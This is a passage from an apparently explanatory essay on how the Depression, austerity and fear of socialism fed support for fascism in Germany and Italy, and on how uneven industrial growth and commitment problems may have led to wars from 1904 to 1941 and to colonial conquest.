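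District totals sometimes put firm limits on how many members of a group voted Nazi. If farmers are 60 per cent of a district's voters and 70 per cent of the district votes Nazi, the other voters can supply at most 40 of those 70 percentage points. At least 30 must come from farmers, so at least half of the farmers voted Nazi. Often, though, the limits are too wide to help. King and colleagues give the example of a district with 635 Nazi votes and 247 domestic employees, where anywhere from none to all of the domestic employees may have voted Nazi.

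Earlier scholars had used either firm limits on the possible values in each area or statistical patterns across areas. Richard Hamilton, for example, studied about two dozen areas where nearly everyone was of the same class, which gave him reliable answers for places that may not have been typical. King and colleagues combined the two methods for almost the whole country. They calculated the limits in each of 681 districts, then used the statistical pattern across districts to choose the most likely values within those limits.

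They still had to estimate thirty unknown shares in each district from only eleven known totals. They divided the workforce into five groups and voters' choices into six, with not voting and the smallest parties counted together as one choice. Story B is a danger whenever the same group votes differently in different places, so they sorted the districts into six sets by religion and unemployment level and made separate estimates for each. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, and they say that no method can give a definitive answer. As a check, they applied the method to the one point that historians hardly dispute, the Nazis' weakness among Catholics. They estimated that 44 per cent of Protestants and 16 per cent of Catholics voted for the party.

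### The unemployed and the shopkeepers

On these estimates, the unemployed were less likely than other Germans to vote for Hitler. They turned mostly to the Communists and, in Protestant areas, also to the Social Democrats. Employed blue-collar and white-collar workers in Protestant areas voted for the Nazis at about the same rate as the country as a whole.

The Nazis did best among people whom the slump had made poorer but who were unlikely to lose their work. Most were self-employed people such as shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers and lawyers. In Protestant areas the Nazis also did well among domestic employees and people who worked for their own relatives, many of them on farms. King and colleagues call these groups the working poor. Unemployment insurance was of no use to a shopkeeper whose takings had halved, because he had no employer to dismiss him.

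King and colleagues attribute the split to what each party offered. The Communists promised to take property into common ownership, which appealed to people who had none. The Nazis defended private property while denouncing big business and war reparations, and in March 1930 they published a detailed programme for farmers. Hitler tried to win over the unemployed but had little success.

In majority-Catholic areas, domestic workers mostly stayed loyal to the Centre Party, which had close ties to the Church. Priests told their congregations not to vote Nazi, and Catholic organisations ran local welfare programmes. The Nazis wanted each farm to pass undivided to a single heir and the other children to resettle in the east. This policy had little appeal in the south and west, where families could live off a small plot. But the self-employed leaned towards the Nazis in most Catholic areas too.

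Some of these estimates are hard to take literally. For July 1932 the method gives the Nazis about 91 per cent of all self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment. That is a share of everyone entitled to vote, not just those who voted, and about a fifth of the electorate either stayed at home or chose a tiny party. For the estimate to be right, nearly every self-employed person in these areas would have had to vote, and nearly all of them for the Nazis. In Catholic areas with high unemployment, the self-employed voted strongly for the Social Democrats and the Centre, which King and colleagues cannot explain. I would trust the direction of the main findings more than any single percentage. At least one of them, the weak Nazi vote among the unemployed, matches what several other scholars had found by different methods.

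King and colleagues also estimated how people moved between parties, and the results were consistent with these findings. Between 1930 and July 1932, in Protestant areas, about half of those who had not voted or had backed small parties switched to the Nazis, compared with only 1 or 2 per cent of Communist voters. The conservative nationalists and the liberals also lost heavily.

This evidence shows which groups the Nazis attracted more than others, but it does little to explain why the party's support grew from 2 to 31 per cent. Many historians, among them Thomas Childers and Jürgen Falter, describe the Nazis as a catch-all party of protest because nearly every group moved towards them. King and colleagues reply that in most elections, in most countries, nearly every group moves in the same direction by a similar amount. They think a depression of this size would have made voters anywhere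 desert the governing parties, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Testing whether the depression caused the swing requires comparing places it hit harder with places it hit less.

### Austerity and bank failures

Heinrich Brüning, a Centre Party politician, became chancellor in March 1930 and governed largely by emergency decree. He cut public pay, pensions and unemployment benefits and raised taxes to balance the budget, partly hoping that visible suffering would persuade the victors of the First World War to cancel reparations. Germans called him the Hunger Chancellor. Between 1930 and 1932, after adjusting for price changes, national government spending fell by 14 per cent and state spending by 8 per cent.

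Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used local spending figures for 98 cities to test whether the Nazis gained more where the cuts were deeper. They measured spending and votes in standard deviations; about two thirds of cities usually lie within one standard deviation of the average. Where spending fell by one standard deviation more, the Nazi vote was about 0.4 of a standard deviation higher, after allowing for unemployment, house-building (as a sign of economic activity) and anything about a city that stayed the same throughout. In an earlier version of the study, *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2017), they estimated that one standard deviation of austerity raised the Nazi vote by 2 to 5 percentage points.

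Economic trouble may have led some cities both to cut spending more and to vote Nazi more. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, the share of each city's 1929 budget that came from the national government. When the government cut these transfers, the cities that depended on them most had to cut most, whatever their own politicians wanted. This method gave a slightly larger effect than the simple comparison. It assumes that dependent cities were not already turning towards the Nazis for other reasons. These cities did not differ detectably from others in religion, unemployment or house-building.

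The data for 1,024 smaller districts covered taxes but not spending. A rise of one standard deviation in the average tax rate was associated with a Nazi vote 0.16 to 0.19 of a standard deviation higher in March 1933 than in 1930. In comparisons of 1930 with the two elections of 1932, however, the effect of income tax halved and the effect of the tax on wages vanished. The Nazis became the largest party in the 1932 elections, and the 1933 election was not free, so the tax evidence is much weaker than the headline result of a quarter to half a standard deviation suggests.

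A comparison across state borders is more convincing. Neighbouring districts on either side of a border had similar economies and politics, but their state governments had cut spending and raised taxes to different degrees. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared 1,080 such pairs. The district with one standard deviation more austerity had a Nazi vote about a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

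Austerity's effect on the Nazi vote was larger in country districts and in places with many civil servants and self-employed people, and smaller where there were many blue-collar workers. Unemployment was associated with a higher Nazi vote in some calculations and a lower one in others. Both findings agree with King and colleagues. Cuts to health and welfare had the strongest association with the Nazi vote. Death rates were higher where those cuts were deeper, and allowing for deaths reduced the association by about a third. This suggests that austerity increased the Nazi vote partly by causing suffering, although the evidence on deaths covers only about fifty large cities.

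Economists have argued for decades about whether Brüning had any choice but austerity. Knut Borchardt held that he had little, because Germany could not borrow abroad and had tied its currency to gold. If he was right, austerity was one way the slump reached voters, not a separate cause of the Nazis' rise. Brüning's successors loosened policy in late 1932, and the Nazi vote then fell by four points. The economy was also starting to recover, so the two effects are hard to separate.

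Doerr and colleagues studied the failure of Danatbank, Germany's second-largest bank, in July 1931. A large textile firm had defaulted on loans worth 80 per cent of the bank's capital. When the scale of the losses became public, depositors across the country rushed to withdraw their money, and the government closed the banks for three weeks.

Doerr and colleagues used a 1929 handbook listing the banks of 5,610 companies to find which cities depended on Danatbank. They counted a city as exposed if it had a branch of the bank or many firms connected to it, and just under half of their 209 cities were. Incomes fell by 7.8 percentage points more in exposed cities than elsewhere. Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote share rose by an average of 17.2 points, with exposed cities gaining up to 2.9 points more than the others. The two groups had similar voting patterns and economic trends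 before the bank failed, so Danatbank is unlikely to have simply lent in places that were already turning to Hitler.

Hardship alone does not explain this result. Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis and did about as much economic harm to the cities that relied on it, but the Nazi vote did not surge there in the same way. The difference seems to be that Danatbank's manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, was a prominent Jewish banker, and Nazi newspapers blamed him personally for the crisis. The effect was larger where antisemitism was already established. In cities exposed to Danatbank that had a record of pogroms or of voting for antisemitic parties before 1914, the extra Nazi gain was 6 points, about twice the figure for exposed cities in general. After 1933 the exposed cities also had more attacks on synagogues and higher rates of deportation.

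If the collapse of Danatbank added 2.9 points in just under half the cities, it explains only about 1.3 points of the average city's 17-point swing. However, as with the English vote on reform, comparing places misses the effects they all shared, and Germans across the country lived through the bank closures and read about the decrees. The national effects of the bank failures and austerity may therefore have been much larger.

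### The same slump in other countries

The Great Depression was worldwide, but most democracies survived it. Output fell about as far in the United States as in Germany, and unemployment was very high in both the United States and Norway, but no large extremist party emerged in either country.

de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, looked for what made the difference. They collected the results of 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939 and added up the votes for parties that wanted to replace the system of government and not just the people running it. On average, such parties had under 4 per cent of the vote before the Depression and almost 11 per cent at their peak afterwards. Most of the increase went to the far right. The Communists made large gains in a few countries, such as Chile, Greece and France, but in general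 did not profit much from what many people at the time saw as a crisis of capitalism.

The more an economy had shrunk over several years, the larger the fascist vote tended to be. A single bad year before an election did not predict much. The effect was greatest in countries that had not been democracies before 1914, countries that had lost the First World War, and countries where a party needed only a small share of the vote to enter parliament. Germany met all three conditions, and because they also overlapped in other countries, it is hard to say which mattered most.

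In a country that has been democratic for generations, voters and officials are used to democracy, and established parties can lose an election without the system collapsing. Defeat in war tends to discredit whichever government signs the peace. In Germany, many people associated parliamentary democracy with the Treaty of Versailles, which had imposed reparations.

The role of electoral rules is less clear. A low threshold let the Nazis keep seats in parliament in 1928 with 2.6 per cent of the vote, and a higher one would have shut them out. But a low threshold does not help a party that already has a third of the vote. The historian Richard Evans, cited by Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, argues that other electoral systems might have given the Nazis even more seats in 1932. If so, low thresholds matter because they keep small extremist parties in parliament until a slump arrives.

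One country can also distort a comparison of 28 countries. Some historians hold that a powerful class of large landowners before 1914 prepared the ground for fascism. After 1929 fascist parties averaged 9.2 per cent of the vote in countries that had had such a class and 3.2 per cent elsewhere, but the difference is not statistically significant, and it disappears when de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke leave out Germany. A 2012 draft of their article also cites a dissenter, the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, who found that poor economic performance did not consistently predict either the decline of democracy or the growth of anti-democratic support among ordinary people.

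### Italy before the slump

Mussolini became prime minister in October 1922, seven years before the Depression began. Italian fascism grew out of the aftermath of the First World War, and many historians have argued that its backers mainly feared a socialist revolution like Russia's.

Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues (2020) tested this argument town by town in *War, Socialism and the Rise of Fascism*. The Italian Socialist Party had opposed entering the First World War, in which the country suffered heavy losses and gained less than many Italians had expected. The Socialists won 32.3 per cent of the vote in the 1919 election and became the largest party. By then the party's revolutionary wing, which wanted "to do as in Russia", had taken control. Strikes and riots spread over the next year, and in September 1920 workers occupied factories across the country.

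Fascist squads were attacking Socialists in the countryside by 1921, and Fascism was stronger where the Socialists had been strong. Socialist strength may have frightened people into supporting Fascism, but it is equally possible that some towns were simply more turbulent and produced extremists of every kind.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared towns by the number of foot soldiers they had lost in the war, because these deaths strengthened the Socialists for reasons unconnected with the towns' earlier politics. Towns that lost more men had been no different economically or in how they voted before 1914, but they voted Socialist in much larger numbers in 1919. These towns later had more Fascist violence, were more likely to have a local branch of the party by the end of 1921, and gave the Fascists more votes in 1924. In their summary on the economics site VoxEU, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate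 that fear of socialism explains up to 15 per cent of the rise in the Fascist vote between 1919 and 1924.

Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that the war deaths also helped the Fascists directly, by making bereaved towns more nationalist or by embittering veterans. Towns with more deaths did not vote more for other nationalist parties or build more war memorials, and veterans did not consistently support the Fascists. Droughts and deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic also raised the Socialist vote and were followed by more Fascist activity, although these results are less precise.

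The new Fascist votes came from people who had previously voted for the centre-right, not from the Socialists. Many had come to think the centre-right was too weak to stop a revolution. The effects were much larger where there were landowners' associations or many rich residents, and wealthy Italians gave money to the movement. Socialist and Catholic leagues organised farm workers and peasants against landowners, and the Fascist squads broke up these leagues by force.

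The 1924 vote is the weakest of the three measures, because Mussolini had governed for eighteen months by then and his squads intimidated voters. The branches and the violence of 1921 are better evidence, since they came before he took office. An effect of up to 15 per cent leaves most of the Fascist rise unexplained. That figure excludes any fear that all towns shared, though, and every newspaper covered the factory occupations.

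Italy also complicates the theory that elites share power to avoid revolution. By 1919 practically all Italian men could vote, but the landowners' opponents used their votes to support a party that talked of revolution. When the landowners felt threatened, they paid for violence instead of offering further concessions, and the state often let it happen. The Swedish Conservatives had chosen to make concessions in 1918, but they faced a labour movement that would settle for reform, whereas the leaders of the Italian Socialists said openly that they would not.

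### Job loss at one remove

Unemployment could have increased support for the Nazis even if the unemployed did not vote for them. The Communists' share of the German vote rose from 10.6 per cent in 1928 to 16.9 per cent in November 1932, and much of the increase came from unemployed people. In the 2017 version of their paper, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues attribute much of the growth in Nazi support to middle-class voters who were afraid of the Communists. If that is right, job losses in Germany had the same effect as war deaths in Italy, strengthening the far left and so leading people who feared it to support fascism.

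None of these German studies measures that path as Acemoglu and colleagues did for Italy. One could check whether the Nazis gained more in 1932 in places where the Communists had done well in 1930. That test would need something like the Italian war deaths to separate the effect of fear from that of shared hardship. Changes in the two parties' votes over time give only mixed support. Both parties gained votes until July 1932, but in November the Communists gained again while the Nazis lost two million votes.

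Fear of socialism may have mattered more to the few people who decided who would govern than to voters. The Nazi vote was falling when President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, on the advice of conservatives who expected to control him. Mussolini's party had about 35 of the 535 seats in parliament when the king asked him to form a government. Hitler could hardly have become chancellor without the largest party behind him, so the slump mattered a great deal in Germany. But voters in both countries had not given the fascists a majority before they took office.

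In Germany, most of the unemployed looked to the left rather than to the Nazis. The evidence supports a narrower link between the slump and fascism, through people who became poorer but still had a shop, a farm or a salary to lose. There were millions of them, many already blamed the new democracy for Germany's defeat in the First World War, and enough of them turned to the Nazis, who promised to protect what they had. The slump almost certainly increased the Nazi vote, but no one has shown by how much. The effects found in local studies account for a few of the nearly twenty percentage points the party gained between 1930 and July 1932. In Italy, the sequence began with a war, and conservatives turned to the Fascists without a depression.

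If Bauer was right, mechanization's role was to bring Germany a few years of heavy investment that ended abruptly. The first people to lose their jobs were those who had been building the new factories.

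## Uneven industrial growth and war between states

Industrial growth could also lead to war by making some states stronger and their neighbours afraid. Mokyr's points about wages and emigration do not cover this.

### How industry moved power

In 1750 China and South Asia made more than half of the world's manufactured goods, because most of the world's craft workers lived there. Steam power and factories broke the link between population and output. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these shares of world manufacturing, in per cent:

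| | 1750 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Russia | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| United States | 0.1 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
| China | 32.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The United States overtook Britain in total industrial output before 1900, and Germany did so shortly before the First World War. Paul Bairoch's index of industrial output per head, reproduced in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, was 115 for Britain, 85 for Germany and 20 for Russia in 1913. Germany had about 67 million people and Britain about 46 million, so Germany's total output was about 8 per cent larger. A table on Fordham University's history site gives Germany 17.7 per cent of world industry in 1913 and Britain 14.0. The German figure is probably a misprint for 15.7, the League of Nations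 estimate, which would make Germany's lead about 12 per cent.

Output is only a rough guide to military strength. In 1860 China's share of world manufacturing output was almost the same as Britain's, yet British and French troops occupied Beijing that year. China's output was mostly handmade cloth and household goods, whereas a modern army needed steel, coal and engineering works. Germany gained fastest in these industries. Its mines produced a quarter as much coal and lignite as Britain's in the early 1860s and two thirds as much by 1900–04. By 1913 it made more than twice as much steel as Britain.

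### Why a power shift might lead to war

In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed what became known as power transition theory. He argued that peace is most secure when one state is clearly the strongest, and that war becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order becomes about as powerful. In 1981 Robert Gilpin made a related argument. The leading state sets the rules of trade and territory in its own favour, but its rivals grow faster, and the rules stop matching the distribution of power. In his account, a great war has usually decided which state sets the new rules.

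Neither theory explains why the two sides don't revise the rules instead of fighting. War destroys things they could have shared, so some settlement should suit both better. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why states may fail to reach one. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or they may face a commitment problem, in which the state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep the bargain.

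Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds. In each round, the rising state makes an offer, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes all that remains. The declining state has a 0.8 chance of winning a war in the first round but only a 0.4 chance in the second.

In the second round fighting is worth 0.4 to the declining state, so the rising state will offer 0.4 and no more. In the first round the most it can do is hand over the whole prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 to the declining state, while fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so it fights. If its chance were going to fall only to 0.7, peace could be worth 1.7 and the rising state could buy it off. With chances *q*₁ now and *q*₂ later, the declining state fights when

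2*q*₁ − *q*₂ > 1.

The rising state would be willing to promise more than 0.4 in the second round, but nothing would then force it to keep that promise. The two sides may therefore fight even if they understand each other perfectly.

The example so far assumes that war causes no losses. The table adds a war that destroys a quarter of the remaining prize, and then adds a third round.

| Chance of winning, round by round | Share destroyed by war | Value of fighting now | Best possible peace | Result |
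|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | none | 1.6 | 1.4 | war |
| 0.8, 0.7 | none | 1.6 | 1.7 | peace |
| 0.8, 0.4 | a quarter | 1.2 | 1.3 | peace |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | a quarter | 1.8 | 1.6 | war |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | a quarter | 1.8 | 1.9 | peace |

The cost of war restores peace in the two-round case. Adding a third round brings war back, because the declining state now expects a small share in two later rounds instead of one. In the last row, its chances of winning fall just as far but more slowly. It is still strong enough in the second round to demand a good share, and the prospect of that share keeps it from fighting in the first. Whether a shift in power leads to war therefore depends on its speed as well as its size.

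These results also depend on who makes the offers. If the declining state made them, it would keep whatever peace saved in the later rounds, and the best peace in the fourth row would be worth 2.1 instead of 1.6. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a condition that holds whoever makes the offers. War is certain when the amount the rising state could win by fighting grows, from one round to the next, by more than a war would destroy. Powell noticed that Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote has the same logic, with the organised poor in place of the declining state.

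In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had volunteers play a two-round game of this kind in a laboratory, with the rising side making the offers. There were fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) reaches a similar result in theory for trade conflicts. A larger shift or smaller losses from war make a preventive war more likely, while a slow decline lets the two sides sign a lasting settlement.

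In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* later applied this argument to AI.

The rising state could avoid war by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon mentions the old diplomatic custom of compensation, by which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Chadefaux shows that shifts in power never lead to war if states can bargain over the sources of their power, so when a shift does lead to war, such bargaining must have been impossible or too difficult. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* makes a similar point about weapons programmes. The threat of attack deters a state from starting a programme that its rivals can see, so the danger comes from programmes that might be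 hidden.

These objections are more convincing for armaments than for economic growth. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships, which inspectors or spies could count. But no government could credibly promise to have fewer steelworks in twenty years, and few would want to.

### Germany, Russia and Britain in 1914

Railways had already helped to bring on one war between great powers. Japan attacked Russia in 1904, before the Trans-Siberian Railway could bring Russian troops east in large numbers. The timing fits the preventive motive, which Levy sums up in *Preventive War* as "better now than later". Fearon instead stresses that the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at even, while the Russians were almost sure they would win and so made no real concessions. The two explanations are compatible, since the railway gave Japan a reason to attack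 soon and Russian overconfidence ensured that Japan received no acceptable offer before then.

German generals similarly feared Russia ten years later. Their war plan was to defeat France within about six weeks, before Russia could assemble its army, and then move the troops east. Russia rebuilt its forces after its defeat by Japan, and French loans paid for railways towards the German border. A 1914 programme was to enlarge Russia's peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had told the emperor in December 1912 that war was inevitable and that the sooner it came, the better.

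However, industrial growth did not clearly favour Russia. On the Fordham figures, Russian industry produced 2.6 times as much in 1905–13 as in 1885–94 and German industry 2.2 times as much, but Russia had started from so little that the gap in output roughly doubled. On Bairoch's figures, Germany was also pulling further ahead in industrial output per head. German leaders feared Russia's population, army and railways. Industry mattered because it gave a poor but populous country the means to move its soldiers to the front on time, and a good part of the money for this came from France.

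Fearon sees this as a case in which the two sides could not make a bargain. Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, had a large Slav population and feared that a stronger Russia would use Serbia to stir up unrest among them. Russia could have promised to leave the Balkans alone, but everyone knew it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. Yet Fearon does not think this problem alone caused the war. When Austria sent its ultimatum to Serbia in July 1914, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept it. Fear of the future made them more willing to take that risk, but Russia did not accept the ultimatum. Fearon also cites Levy's view that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause a war.

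People who blame the war on industrial competition usually have the rivalry between Britain and Germany in mind, and its timing fits power transition theory. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (2022) treats Britain's shrinking lead as a plausible reason why a system of rival coalitions tipped from peace into war, though a model that fits one war could also fit several other explanations.

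The events of 1914 fit less well. Britain was the declining state, but it did not attack Germany. Germany did not set out to fight Britain that summer either, and its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped to keep Britain neutral. Germany had begun to build a battle fleet in 1898, but Britain outbuilt it, and by 1912 Germany was shifting money back to its army. The two countries were also among each other's best customers. Britain joined the war after Germany invaded Belgium, mainly because it would not let one power dominate the Continent. German industry added to that old fear, because a Germany that had beaten France would have been far stronger than any Continental power Britain had faced since Napoleon.

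The alliances better explain why a murder in Sarajevo became a general war. Germany promised to support Austria, its only dependable ally, Russia backed Serbia, and France had a treaty with Russia. Germany's only plan for fighting Russia began with an attack on France, so a war between Austria and Serbia could hardly stay local.

The timing of the First World War also counts against a simple story of power shifts. *Better Now Than Later* (Snyder, 2014) points out that every great power on the Continent thought 1914 a favourable year for war, although Russia should have wanted to wait if Germany was declining relative to it. Snyder takes this as a sign of the limits of the bargaining theory. A summary of the article by SIWPS, an institute at Columbia University, says that worries about allies and conditions at home influenced each government's calculations. A state that expects to be stronger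 in three years may still fight now if it doubts that its ally will support it then.

Governments also misjudged how a war would be fought. Repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, but Europeans increasingly believed that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short, an error Van Evera (1984) called "the cult of the offensive". According to Good Authority, a political science site, each of the continental powers would have been tactically better off defending. Instead, their plans for immediate attack frightened their neighbours and made preventive war look like a solution. In Fearon's analysis, a first-strike advantage can rule out any peaceful bargain, but only if it is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that leaders thought it was that large in 1914, since they had lived at peace with the same weapons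 for years. More probably, their belief in attack narrowed the range of acceptable deals and left less time to find one.

Other explanations of the First World War start with domestic politics. Solingen (2014), in *Domestic Coalitions, Internationalization, and War*, explains the war by the coalitions that dominated politics inside the great powers. In Germany, landowners wanted tariffs on grain, heavy industry wanted tariffs on iron and orders for warships, and the two had backed each other since 1879. Industry may therefore have contributed to war through its owners' demands on the government as well as through its effect on the balance of power.

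Some historians have also argued that Germany's rulers hoped a war would rally the country against the Social Democrats, but the evidence is weak on the key question of what those rulers expected. A month before the crisis, Bethmann Hollweg said he expected a war to strengthen the Social Democrats.

The expense of arms can also push states towards war. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists the "costs of peace" among the reasons why rational states fight. Powell likewise argues that a state may choose war if deterring a rival for ever costs more than trying to remove it. Germany found it hard to pay for both a large army and a large fleet, partly because its national government could raise few direct taxes. An endless arms race with Russia and France therefore looked worse to Germany than it would have to a government with more revenue.

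### Japan and Germany in the 1930s

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a clear example of a state going to war before its position weakened further. American steel output was about ten times Japan's, and in 1940 Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 per cent. In 1941 the United States, which had supplied most of Japan's oil, stopped selling oil to Japan. Japanese planners estimated that their stocks would run out in less than two years.

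In the two-round example, a state with less than an even chance of winning now never fights, however quickly it is declining. Japan fought at much worse odds. But the example assumes that the rising state will give up the entire prize to keep the peace, whereas the United States demanded that Japan withdraw from China. A state offered bad enough peace terms may prefer war even with a poor chance of winning.

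The slump helped the Nazis take power in Germany. Hitler wanted to conquer land in eastern Europe, though no shift in industrial output made this necessary. Germany's relative strength did affect his timing. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest, because its lead in armaments would shrink after that.

Britain and France let the best moment for a preventive war pass. German rearmament was the kind of large, rapid shift in power that should provoke one, but they did not resist even when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936. Powell explains the next three years as a process of learning, in which Britain made larger and larger concessions because it did not know how much would satisfy Hitler. This uncertainty delayed the war until Britain became confident that nothing it was willing to give would be enough. Days before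 the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, admitted that he could see no way of "accommodating him".

### Testing the link across many wars

Organski and Jacek Kugler looked beyond the two world wars by comparing pairs of leading powers between 1860 and 1975. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one state overtook the other, and in none of the remaining cases. Graham Allison later counted sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war.

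Both counts depend on a few choices about which states and periods qualify, and several of the wars are the same war counted separately for different states. *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama 1992) starts from a wider set of 119 wars between 1495 and 1975 that involved at least one great power. In 64 of them, great powers fought on both sides. Very few of these became world wars, so world wars remain hard to study by counting.

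Larger studies use every pair of states in every year. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, found no relationship between equality of strength and war from 1816 to 2001. He argues that differences in strength between states change little over time, and that states in one region usually became independent together, so they have similar strength as well as new and disputed borders. Once he controlled for the conditions in which states had entered the international system, equality no longer predicted military disputes either. These results are evidence against power transition theory, which holds that equality makes war more likely.

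It does less damage to the commitment argument, which concerns the strength that leaders *expect*. Two states can be unequal for decades without alarm, and a weaker state that is expected to catch up may be at risk of attack long before it does. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) modelled future power from information about each state. The more likely a state was to win a future war, the more likely its rival was to start one against it now. This is the best statistical support for the preventive motive, though no one can check the researchers' forecasts against what past leaders believed.

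Ward (2015), in *Relax, Tensors Are Here*, objects that such regressions treat each pair of states as independent of every other pair. In 1914 Britain's decision depended on what Germany did to France, and France's on what Germany did to Russia. A regression that counts each of these pairs as separate evidence will overstate the certainty of its result. The study Ward was discussing also found that expected changes in strength made war more likely, and that states with similar interests fought much less.

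Power shifts do not account for most wars. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classified 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 and found that 29 per cent, about 23, were preventive or pre-emptive (a pre-emptive war forestalls an attack that seems imminent). States fought the rest to change the status quo in their favour. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, however, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The great powers of that period may have been unusual, or Taylor may have accepted leaders' excuses too readily.

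The best-known exception is also the largest shift in power, from Britain to the United States. The American share of world manufacturing rose from a third of Britain's in 1860 to a quarter more than Britain's in 1900. The two countries had occasions for war but did not fight. In 1895 the United States threatened Britain over its border dispute with Venezuela, and Britain agreed to arbitration. Britain then gave up its claim to share control of a canal across Central America, accepted most of the American case on the Alaskan border, and withdrew much of its Caribbean fleet.

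By the 1890s Britain had little chance of winning a war in North America, because it could not have held Canada. In the two-round example, a state in this position makes concessions. The British were also more worried about Germany, across the North Sea. They expected a tolerable peace with a strong United States, which shared their language and much of their political outlook and had no hostile aims toward Britain itself. A declining state compares war with the peace it expects, so the rising state's likely aims matter as much as its rate of growth.

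Advanced industrialisation may make states less warlike. *Modern Peace* (Castelli, 2016) found that more industrialised economies were significantly less likely to take part in fatal military conflicts, whether or not they were democratic or capitalist. The study uses World Bank data covering the decades after 1945, when nuclear weapons and American alliances also kept many rich countries from fighting each other, so it cannot show that industry would have had the same effect in 1914.

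### Why industrial wars killed so many

The First World War killed about ten million people and wounded about twenty million. Historians disagree about how much industry did to cause the war, but hardly anyone doubts that industry made it so deadly.

Railways let governments deploy millions of soldiers at once, and Germany moved about three million in the first two weeks of the First World War. Factories then kept armies supplied for years. When the Allied blockade cut off the natural nitrates Germany used to make explosives, chemists made substitutes using nitrogen from the air. British guns fired some 1.5 million shells in the week before the Somme offensive of 1916, but German machine-gunners who survived the barrage helped kill more than 19,000 British soldiers on the first day. Disease had usually killed more soldiers than combat in earlier wars, whereas shells and bullets caused most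 soldiers' deaths on the Western Front.

The same technology made the war long. Defenders could bring reinforcements by rail faster than attackers could advance on foot, so neither side could defeat the other until one ran out of men and materials. Leaders had not expected a long war. Mokyr told Axios that technology had changed faster than ever before and people had not absorbed this. Past wars gave leaders some reason to expect a short one. According to figures Powell cites, the 78 interstate wars between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only 13 lasted three years or more.

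The governments of 1914 misjudged how the war would go, which helps explain why they fought such a deadly one. In the two-round example, war is worth fighting if it destroys nothing, but not if it destroys a quarter of the prize. Had these governments foreseen four years of trench warfare, they would probably have feared the war more than the shift in power. By this reasoning, industrial weapons should have kept the peace, and they failed to partly because so few leaders understood them.

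The Second World War killed at least sixty million people, more than half of them civilians. Bombers destroyed whole cities, but a great many victims died by simpler means, such as hunger, forced labour or shooting at close range. Mass death was also possible without industry. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 killed perhaps twenty million people, mostly through famine and disease, when China had hardly begun to industrialise.

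### Conquest after the gap had opened

Europe's colonial wars also resulted from uneven growth, but in a different way. A commitment problem arises while the balance of power is shifting and the weaker side may soon become the stronger. By the late nineteenth century, the balance had already shifted toward industrial Europe and away from most of Africa and Asia. The conquerors did not fear losing their advantage, so they had no reason to hurry except to get ahead of one another.

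Industrial states attacked weaker ones because they could now win with few losses. In the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, British steamships towed warships up Chinese rivers and destroyed junks that could not effectively return fire. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, modern rifles and artillery killed more than ten thousand Sudanese and lost about fifty men. A weaker state could still survive by making concessions, as Siam did when it gave up territory to France and Britain. But each concession made the next demand harder to refuse, and the stronger side had little to lose by breaking its word.

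The industrial gap cannot explain every conquest. The British East India Company took control of Bengal after 1757, when India's share of world manufacturing was more than ten times Britain's, and it dominated most of the subcontinent by 1818, before industry gave European armies much advantage. Indian rulers were divided, and the company paid its largely Indian army from Indian taxes. South Asia's share of manufacturing fell mostly after conquest. Part of that fall reflects Europe's growth, but Indian manufacturing output per head also fell, from 7 in 1750 to 2 in 1913 on Bairoch's index. British machine-made cloth ruined many Indian spinners and weavers, and the colonial government did not protect them with tariffs.

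Some states acquired modern weapons before anyone conquered them. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and cannon abroad and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan built its own industry after 1868, partly from fear of sharing China's fate, and by 1895 it had beaten China and taken Taiwan as a colony.

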